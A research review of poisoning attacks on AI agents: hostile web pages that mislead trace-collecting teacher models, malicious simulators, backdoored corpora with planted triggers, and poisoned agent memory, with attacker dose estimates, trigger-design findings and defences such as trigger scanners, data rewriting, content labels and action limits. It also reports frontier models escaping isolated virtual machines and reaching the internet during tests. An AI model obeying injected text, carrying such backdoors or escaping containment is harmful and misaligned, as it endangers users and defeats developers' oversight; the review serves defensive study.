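A hostile page can affect a model's weights either as a document in a training corpus or through the recorded behaviour of an agent that visits it. The page may be the same in both cases, but the attacker has much less control over the training examples when an agent produces them.

The table compares the six cases. The amounts of poison come from experiments with different agents and goals, so comparing them doesn't show which attacks are more efficient.

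| Case | What the attacker must control | Who produces the malicious action | Where the effect lodges | What activates it | How much poison the experiments used | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered rewards or transitions | Rewards or transitions during training | The learner | The learned policy | Nothing further | Varies with how far the target policy falls short of the best one | Train again in the true environment |
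| Malicious simulator | The simulator's code, but not the reward | The learner | Model weights | A trigger in the observation | Trigger on 0.3% to 1% of steps, plus some random steps | Train again in an independent simulator |
| Hostile pages during trace collection | A page or tool that the teacher uses | The teacher, then the student that copies it | The student's weights | The same injected text | 200 conversations, or 1,242 single steps on the web | Drop the poisoned traces and train again |
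| Text in a fixed corpus | Documents that reach the corpus | The attacker, who writes the command into the documents | Model weights | A file path or a planted string | About 500,000 documents in the main runs | Drop the documents and train again |
| Poisoned memory | Text on a page that the agent reads | The deployed agent | Stored memory | A related later task | One page | Delete the entry and any copies |
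| Deployed agent | A page or tool result | The deployed agent | The current context | Reading it | As little as one false passage in ten | End the session, though completed actions remain |

For the four cases that involve training, the last column gives the thorough remedy, which is also the most demanding. Less demanding remedies, such as further training on clean data, had mixed results. An online learner attacked through its rewards or transitions might recover on its own if it keeps exploring after the tampering stops, because its new experience then comes from the true environment.

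### The formal difference

Suppose a developer trains an agent on a set D of observation–action pairs. An attacker who poisons this dataset adds *k* pairs of their own:

D† = D + {(o₁†, a₁†), …, (oₖ†, aₖ†)}

An attacker who poisons a dataset writes every added observation-action pair and decides how many to add. In a text corpus, the attacker writes documents instead of pairs.

An attacker who poisons the environment replaces the true environment E with an altered one, E†, and an agent with policy π then produces the data. The probability of a particular run is

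P(run) = Πₜ E†(oₜ | everything so far) × π(aₜ | oₜ),

where Π means that the terms for all the steps are multiplied together. The attacker controls only the first term, which determines what the agent sees. The second term, what the agent does about it, belongs to the victim's model.

How much poisoned data an agent collects depends on the actions it chooses, as the two-action example from the section on rewards and transitions shows. Suppose the attacker diverts the agent to the empty state 30% of the times it chooses A. An agent that always chooses A then spends about 23% of its steps in the empty state (0.3 / 1.3), while an agent that always chooses B never goes there, so its log is clean even though the environment is poisoned.

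If the agent learns as it goes, its policy after each round depends on data that its previous policy collected:

πₙ₊₁ = update(πₙ, runs of πₙ in E†)

Memory has the same structure, except that the stored text *m* changes instead of the policy's weights. A deployed agent without memory produces a single run, and nothing is updated afterwards. A planner uses E† directly, without examples.

Rathbun and colleagues similarly distinguish "inner loop" from "outer loop" attacks on reinforcement learning. An inner-loop attacker interferes while the agent is interacting with the environment, and has to choose each change before knowing what will follow. An outer-loop attacker edits the stored experience afterwards, having seen the whole run. Outer-loop attacks are more powerful but usually require malware on the training machine. Daze, an inner-loop attack, performed nearly as well as the best outer-loop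 attacks on Atari games, so an attacker without hindsight is not necessarily much less effective.

### Access to the source instead of the data

An attacker who poisons an environment can reach a later stage of training than one who posts documents on the web and waits for a crawler, and at that stage a few hundred examples can be enough. Neither attacker needs direct access to the training pipeline, so Boisvert and colleagues are too broad when they write that all earlier poisoning work assumed such access. If a developer sends a teacher model to collect traces on live websites, the owner of one of those sites can influence post-training data without ever seeing it. Hu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they describe attacks on the later stages of training as out of reach for ordinary web users, and post-training data as usually private and safe.

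Some attacks on environments need far more access than this, such as control of a simulator's code. An attacker's access to a deployed agent's tools also varies. According to *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tampering is easiest when agents discover third-party tools from their descriptions or retrieve user-contributed content. It is harder when agents search the web, because the attacker has to manipulate search rankings, and hardest when an agent is limited to a fixed set of interfaces.

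### Malicious actions in the victim's own format

Agents can only perform actions that their software recognises. Boisvert and colleagues point out that a trace with an action in the wrong format would at best teach the student to issue commands that fail. An attacker who writes traces by hand therefore has to learn the format. This isn't necessary when the attacker misleads the teacher, because the teacher already writes traces in the correct format and in its usual style of reasoning.

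This is more a convenience than a decisive advantage. Many agent frameworks publish their action formats, so a forger can look them up. The corpus attackers succeeded without knowing the format, because clean fine-tuning later taught the model how to issue commands. Hu and colleagues had another model judge the malicious commands their agents produced after reading documents that stated the rule. It rated 98.5% of the commands as executable with the natural trigger and 93.7% with the planted string.

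A trace from a poisoned environment can be easier to detect than a forged one, even though the teacher model's action is genuine. One guardrail caught 69.3% of the web samples from the poisoned environment but only 3.2% of those that Boisvert and colleagues had poisoned directly. The teacher's action may look natural, but the injected text that led to it is still in the observation, whereas a forger can leave such text out. Two other guardrails caught none of the environment-poisoned samples, which was slightly worse than their results on the directly poisoned ones. The researchers think the injected text misled the guardrails as well as the teacher.

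### An environment that responds

A web server can send one page to an agent and another to a person, or withdraw the hostile version after a few days, whereas a stored example is the same for everyone who reads it. None of the experiments in the six cases tested a page whose content varied by visitor, so it is unknown how much this helps an attacker. Several of them did use hidden text, which is a simpler way to show an agent something that a person doesn't see.

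Fixed data can also have changeable parts, such as images that a dataset lists only by web address, or the script that the memorised command downloads in the corpus attack.

The experiments give better evidence for attacks that respond to the agent's actions. Both Daze and the online attack of Rakhsha and colleagues punish the agent only for actions the attacker doesn't want. A fixed set of examples can't do this because it is set before the learner acts.

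### Poison that feeds on itself

An agent that has learned to prefer the lamp seller's shop will visit it more often and so read more of the seller's text. Rakhsha and colleagues mention clickbait as a case where the feedback loop in online learning helps an attacker. An article with a misleading headline gets more clicks, and a news site that learns from clicks which articles to show will then show it to more people, who also click on it.

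Among the six cases, only the memory case provides direct evidence of such growth, in the copied entries of the *MemoryDojo* tests. The two reinforcement-learning attacks have the opposite feedback, because the attacker has less to do once the learner complies.

The trace-collection experiments had no loop, because the teacher's weights stayed fixed and the researchers trained each student once. A loop could form if a developer used the student to collect the next batch of traces.

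### What the data shows afterwards

In principle, a developer who suspects a backdoor can search a fixed dataset for the examples that caused it. Data from a poisoned environment can accurately record how the altered environment behaves, in which case no single example is wrong. In the two-action example, the log would correctly show that A sometimes leads to an empty state. Only a comparison with the original environment would reveal the change. A log from late in training might not even contain those transitions, because by then the agent would mostly be choosing B.

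Daze does leave a pattern in the data, but a user whose only simulator is malicious again has nothing clean to compare it with.

Stored web traces are a weaker example, because the injected text is in the trace and a person who read it would probably recognise the attack. The difficulty is finding a few hundred such traces among tens of thousands, as it is with a poisoned dataset.

False facts are harder to recognise even when someone reads them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* gives the example of a network administration document that describes re-entering one's password at a certain website as standard procedure, which the agent stores as network policy. The document contains no explicit instruction and looks like ordinary office guidance. The study's benchmark checks the agent's memory for the planted content or a paraphrase of it, which works because the researchers know what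 they planted. A user would first have to find out that the website was fraudulent.

### How many poisoned traces to expect

Because the attacker doesn't write the traces, the size of the dose depends on chance and on the victim:

Poisoned traces = traces collected × chance of meeting the page × chance that the teacher complies × chance of passing the filters

Each probability applies only to the traces that got through the stage before. As an invented illustration, suppose a developer collects 54,000 samples, about the size of the web collection in the experiments of Boisvert and colleagues. If 5% of them meet the hostile page, the teacher complies 40% of the time and half of the resulting samples pass the filters, the result is

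54,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 540.

This is above both web thresholds from the direct-poisoning runs (225 samples for any effect, 454 for near-certain success), so it would probably be enough. If the teacher complies only 1% of the time, the number of poisoned samples falls to about 14, which would probably do nothing. With the other rates unchanged, the teacher would have to comply about one time in six to produce 225 poisoned samples, and about one time in three to produce 454.

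An attacker could try to show the page to a resistant teacher more often, but this has a limit. Even if the teacher saw the page in every sample, it would produce only 270 poisoned samples if it complied 1% of the time.

Larger collections favour the attacker, because the number of poisoned samples predicted by the formula grows with the amount of data collected, while the number needed may stay roughly constant, as Souly and colleagues found for simpler backdoors. At 1% compliance, 225 poisoned samples would get through only once the developer in the illustration had collected 900,000 samples, which is a lot for one project but perhaps not for a large laboratory.

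The number of poisoned traces needed also depends on the trigger. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the web data directly, a 100-token trigger written in ordinary prose succeeded in 98.2% of attacks, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking codes of the same length. An attacker who expects few poisoned traces would do better with ordinary prose.

The formula also shows when poisoning could increase from one round of training to the next. After training on poisoned traces, the web student followed the injected text about 92% of the time. If a developer used a student like this as the next teacher and the other rates stayed the same, the second round would contain about 1,240 poisoned samples instead of 540. But if the first round had produced only 14 poisoned samples, the student would probably be no more likely to follow injected text than before training, so the poisoning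 would not increase.

These calculations treat each sample as an independent chance to include the page. In the real web collection, each sample is one step of a longer run, so a single run could contribute several poisoned samples or none. The number of poisoned samples would therefore vary more than the formula implies.

### Is this ordinary data poisoning?

Once a developer has stored the traces, they are a dataset, so one can reasonably argue that environment poisoning is ordinary data poisoning with a less reliable delivery method. Rakhsha and colleagues, who introduced the term, describe their work as a data poisoning attack on reinforcement learning. They add that their results also apply to an agent that learns from a fixed batch of recorded experience, where the attacker edits the records. *A Survey on Agentic Security* also treats hostile pages met during trace collection as an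 extension of training-time poisoning.

When a student model is fine-tuned on stored traces, poisoning the environment amounts to poisoning the dataset. The training procedure receives a pair (o†, a†) with no information about where it came from, so a forged pair has the same effect on the student as an identical pair from a misled teacher. Results about how many samples a backdoor needs, or how well it survives further training, should apply to both. The environment still matters for working out who could have carried out the attack and whether the next set of traces will be poisoned too.

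The argument is much weaker for an agent that learns online. No finished dataset exists before training starts, and each batch depends on what the agent learned from the one before. Deleting the poisoned examples afterwards wouldn't recover the data that a clean environment would have produced. In the two-action example, a developer who removed every visit to the empty state would still have a log in which the agent mostly chose B, because it had already learned from those visits to avoid A.

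Altered dynamics don't fit well either. The survey cites a scheme by Fendley and colleagues that describes poisoning attacks by their poison set, trigger, resulting behaviour and deployment. A planner that receives a false model of the world has no poison set, because it doesn't learn from examples. Daze produces many examples, but each one correctly records what the simulator did. An attacker with access to the data could perhaps forge the same log, as the remark about batch learning implies. The developer's problem would still be different, because cleaning the log would not help if the simulator kept producing the same kind of data.

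Memory poisoning falls outside the usual definitions. Li and colleagues define a fine-tuning attack as manipulation of the dataset, the parameters, the adapters (small add-on sets of weights) or the training interface that takes effect by updating the model. They exclude attacks that work only through prompts or retrieved content. A memory could loosely be called a dataset, which fits attacks such as AgentPoison, where the attacker inserts the records. In the attack by Zou and colleagues, however, the agent writes the record itself after reading a page, and no training takes place. A developer who checked every training example would find nothing wrong, because the poison arrived after training ended.

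## Defences from data collection to the final action

The six cases corrupt an agent at different stages, so a check at one stage can't stop poison that enters later. But all six end in an action, so a defence at the last stage can in principle cover the most cases, though it can't undo what a model has learned.

### Training away from the live web

A hostile page can't mislead an agent that never loads it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that these models now use a stored version of the web. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (November 2026) adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

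OpenAI decided to cut off internet access during frontier model training to contain its models, not to keep hostile pages out. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. The company also had its strongest models attack the barriers, and the models found ways to escape from isolated virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between separate tasks.

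Using stored copies of web pages reduces an agent's exposure to hostile pages as a side effect. Once a developer has stored a page, an attacker can't change that copy, show the agent a different version or respond to what the agent does. The developer can also search the copies before any agent reads them. But a copy keeps whatever was on the page when it was made. Google found planted instructions in Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues showed with Wikipedia that an attacker who knows when pages will be copied can time an edit to match. Boisvert and colleagues ran their web experiment on copied websites with hostile text placed inside them.

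Offline training would therefore have reduced the risk during trace collection, but it would not have stopped the malicious simulator, which needs no internet connection, or poisoned text already in a corpus. It also doesn't protect agents that use the live web after release.

A developer can guard against altered rewards, altered transitions and malicious simulators by inspecting the code and comparing the simulator's behaviour with that of an independent one. Recording a cryptographic hash of the approved version then prevents the supplier from replacing it without the developer noticing. But a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, concludes that signatures, hashes and records of origin make a component more transparent but don't establish that it behaves safely.

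### Tracing examples to their source

If a developer records, for each trace, the address of every page and the name of every tool that the agent used, they can follow up one confirmed attack by finding and dropping every other trace that involved the same page or tool.

Dropping everything collected from a page once a filter flags any sample from it could make an imperfect filter much more useful. The guardrail that caught most of the poisoned web samples raised no false alarms on clean ones, so every sample it flagged came from a hostile page. If the samples it missed came from the same pages, this rule would have removed them too. Boisvert and colleagues call for filtering that takes the collection environment into account, but they did not test any.

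Tracing depends on reliable alarms. On τ-Bench, the filter that caught the most poisoned samples flagged an even larger share of the clean ones, so its alarms would not have identified the hostile tool. Tracing also works less well when an attacker spreads text across many legitimate websites, as someone might do by posting comments to poison a fixed corpus.

### Rewriting data before training

A developer who can't tell which examples are poisoned can rewrite all of them. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model do this before fine-tuning. For each training example, their method finds similar examples in a collection known to be harmless and shows them to the model as a guide. They proved that these guide examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much.

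They tested five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The attacks made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The table compares rewriting to two other defences. CROW changes the training procedure, and CLEANGEN filters suspicious words as the trained model writes. The success rates are averages over all attacks and models, and the times are for one attack on an 8-billion-parameter model.

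| Defence | Attack success | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.68 min |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.48 min |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.34 min |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.15 min |
| CLEANGEN | 49.0% | 33.67 min |

Rewriting with harmless examples took 38.5% more time than no defence. In a separate test on clean data, it did not lower any model's average score on seven standard benchmarks. The remaining risk is large, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, where the attacks still succeeded 44.6% of the time. Rewriting also helped against poison that has no trigger and makes a model more compliant in general. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before any poisoning, 72.0% after such poisoning, and 33.4% when the researchers had rewritten the poisoned data first.

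Halloran and Bhatt did not test their method on agent traces. A rewriter for traces would have to remove malicious tool calls while keeping every legitimate one working. A faithful rewrite also preserves meaning, so rewriting would probably be less effective against a false rule in ordinary prose than against an odd trigger string, as the results of Graf and colleagues suggest.

### Training agents to resist hostile pages

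Developers can also train an agent on pages with planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. *RAISED* and *CoDeL* both work roughly this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have published attack success rates for recent models, mostly between 2% and 4%. These figures are for finished models, so they don't show how much of the resistance comes from this kind of training.

A teacher with the same resistance would often protect its students too. In the earlier illustration, a teacher that complied 3% of the time instead of 40% would produce about 41 poisoned samples, too few to have had any effect in the web experiments. But if every sample contained the hostile text, the teacher would produce about 810 poisoned samples, and the attack would almost certainly succeed.

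The teacher may also be an older or cheaper model that is much less resistant to attack. In reinforcement learning, the model still in training is the one that reads the hostile page, and OpenAI notes that such models may not have completed their safety training. A developer who trains for resistance only in the last stage leaves the earlier stages exposed.

This training helps during trace collection, and also against planted instructions that reach a deployed agent directly or through its memory. It doesn't help against a malicious simulator or false facts.

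### Rewarding each step

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome can leave a backdoor in place. Boisvert and colleagues directly poisoned a student model's training data, then trained the model further on 200 clean customer-service tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. After three rounds, its task success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

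They suggest that a grader which scores each step might penalise a malicious step, but they haven't tested this. Such a grader would probably have made little difference in the experiment above, because the trigger never appeared in the training tasks and the agent had no occasion to leak anything. Step-by-step grading is more promising when the agent trains inside the poisoned environment, where the malicious action occurs.

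Even then, the defence depends on what the grader evaluates. Victims of Daze already receive a reward at every step, but that reward is calculated from the state of the simulated world. A grader that evaluated the action might penalise a robot for suddenly accelerating towards an obstacle.

### Searching a model for hidden triggers

A developer who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, but may be able to recover some of it from the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

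1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings, and the outputs often contain whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, scores each one as a possible trigger and keeps the ten most suspicious.
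4. It places each of the ten before ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score for a candidate *x* is an average over several ordinary prompts *p*:

L(x) = average of [ γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p) ],

where a low value is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model handles its trigger almost separately. H measures how varied the model's output is, with corrections for empty or repetitive text, and D measures how probable its normal answer remains. Both tend to fall when a trigger forces the model into a particular response.

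The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

It found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and in 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

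Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasise that the search requires no knowledge of the trigger or the malicious behaviour. The last step is less general, because they measured the change in behaviour by the similarity of the answers for one task and by a count of security flaws for the other. Detecting an agent that leaks data through a tool call would need another measure.

The method would probably also struggle with many of the triggers that researchers have used on agents. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed output. The company has not tried it on models that also process images, as many web agents do. The tests covered only backdoors that came from fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the method would find a rule that a model learned from thousands of varied documents in pretraining.

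*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a backdoored model memorises its trigger, using a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs related to the subject, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. The test let the model generate text freely and did not repeat Microsoft's whole procedure, but it suggests that a trigger defined by meaning leaves fewer traces than a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues used the model's internals to search for such triggers, starting from a known malicious action. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

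### Detectors that learn what is normal

Watch the Weights, the method that flagged nearly every harmless task in the tests by Boisvert and colleagues, starts from the change that fine-tuning made to the model:

ΔW = weights after fine-tuning − weights before.

The defence reduces this change to a few main directions, then runs clean examples through the model to record how strongly its internal activity normally aligns with them. During use, the defence raises an alarm when the alignment falls outside the recorded range.

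However, fine-tuning changes a model in many legitimate ways, and the directions reflect all of them. If the clean examples contain little of some kind of ordinary work, that work looks abnormal, as happened with the airline tasks on τ-Bench. For the web tasks, the researchers used 10,000 traces that another project had collected on the same copied websites. The detector flagged every attack but also every harmless task, so it did not distinguish between them.

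Other detectors read a model's internal activity more directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a scale where random guessing scores 50%, and some worked without examples of the trigger. But the models were tested under controlled laboratory conditions, and Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found such detection depends heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned.

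### Keeping content apart from instructions

Once an agent is in use, its software can mark outside text as information and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. Some systems label the text or put delimiters around it. Others, such as StruQ, put instructions and data in separate parts of the model's input.

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, measured the effect of such labels on messages between agents. The receiving agent got a hostile message with a request to install a program that would send out private data. Han counted any response other than a refusal as a breach, even if other software later blocked the action. A strong warning that the message was untrusted reduced breaches by 56 to 61 percentage points. A weak warning had only a quarter to a half of that effect.

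The warning helped less when the attacker added a line that made the message seem to come from the local user. The agent's memory mattered more than the label. Records of past success made breaches more common, and records of failure made them rarer. Strong labels also made agents do worse on harmless tasks, by an amount that varied with the model and the software around it.

The same kind of label could protect a teacher during trace collection or a deployed agent while it browses, though Han did not test web pages. The label can't protect against false content, and it doesn't suit skills, because the agent is meant to follow their instructions.

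### Limiting what an agent can do

The most general protection is a rule that software outside the model enforces on the agent's actions. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its current task requires. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) surveys several tools for this. Progent blocks any tool call that a written policy doesn't allow, and AgentSentinel monitors a computer-using agent and can block or reverse its actions.

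Such a rule works whatever the trigger is, because it depends only on the action. If a shop's agent could send customer records only to the shop's own servers, that limit would stop the leak on τ-Bench whether a privacy notice, the customer's city or an old memory had triggered it. A rule against running scripts from unknown addresses would stop the command that Hu and colleagues planted through a training corpus. For a robot with a backdoor, a separate collision-avoidance system could serve the same purpose.

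An attacker can get around limits on an agent's actions by choosing an action that the rules allow. Boisvert and colleagues point out that if an agent has no open connection to the internet, a backdoor could still make it delete data, change permissions or send information through an approved email account. Some substitutes are easier to notice because the agent fails at most of its tasks. When the researchers trained a web agent to visit the attacker's site instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

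Rules about what an agent may do can't catch false information that leads it to a permitted action. If a seller posts a false recall notice about a rival lamp, an agent that believes the notice will buy the seller's lamp instead. The purchase breaks no rule because the shop is approved and the price is normal.

Asking the user to confirm risky actions has the same weakness when the user sees only the agent's summary, which repeats the false claim. It may also fail against pages that can fool people, such as the fake licence page. Confirmation is more useful when the action itself would surprise the user, as with the unrequested reviews and orders in the memory attack by Zou and colleagues. Confirmation requests also slow the agent down, and people who receive many of them may stop reading them carefully.

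It is uncertain how much these limits help in practice. Niu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 resisted attacks better on a platform with extra security features than on an ordinary one, but Claude Opus 4.6 resisted them less well.

### Recording where memories come from

An agent's software can also record where each memory came from and use that record to decide what the agent may recall. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of agents with private and shared memories. It checks a memory when an agent saves it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves into shared memory and when another agent uses it. A new memory derived from an untrusted one inherits part of its risk.

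The system gives each new memory a risk score between 0 and 1, based on eight signals. The memory's source and its history of being passed on account for 44% of the weight, and most of the rest comes from suspicious wording, such as instructions or claims that the memory has been verified. Depending on the score, the system accepts the memory, adds a warning to it, quarantines it or rejects it.

Xiong and colleagues compared the four checks with a filter that used the same scores but acted only at retrieval. In a test where agents chose actions in simulated apps, the four checks raised the rate of successful defence from 65.0% to 88.4% and cut the rate of damage caused by retrieved memories from 21.6% to 0.1%. This is good evidence that checking memories at several points is better than checking them once.

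The system would be less reliable against a false fact in plain language. Under the published weights, such a fact from a web page would score about 0.29, even with the maximum penalty for its source and one mark against its history. That is below the thresholds for keeping a memory out of shared storage (0.34) and for blocking retrieval (0.48). Separate trust rules might still stop it.

After each task, the system raises the trust rating of the memories the agent used if the task succeeded and lowers it if the task failed. A stealthy attack lets the task succeed, so the poisoned memory could become more trusted each time. In the experiments, the system also used the benchmark's answer key to check whether a task had succeeded, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

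### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against someone who knows how it works. The models' own resistance has faced the most demanding tests, because OpenAI trained an automated attacker by rewarding its successes and Gray Swan gives attackers 15 attempts. OpenAI's models also actively looked for ways out through its training barriers, but that is weak evidence about whether a poisoned page could get in. Han's forged sender line, a simple adaptation to warning labels, made the labels less effective.

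Other defences have faced weaker attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove the partial matches that help their scanner, but they did not test this. Halloran and Bhatt tested existing attacks, none of which was designed to survive rewriting. Unless they state otherwise, Xiong and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about their system. Its wording checks look for fixed patterns, and the code containing them is public, so an informed attacker could avoid those phrases. Watch the Weights wasn't tested against an adaptive attacker either, and it was impractical even without one. Neither linking poisoned traces to a shared page nor grading individual steps has been tested against these backdoors at all.

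Attackers have to adapt differently to limits on actions, because no wording can add a forbidden address to a list of permitted ones. They have to find a mistake in the rules or the software that enforces them, or settle for whatever harm the permitted actions can do.
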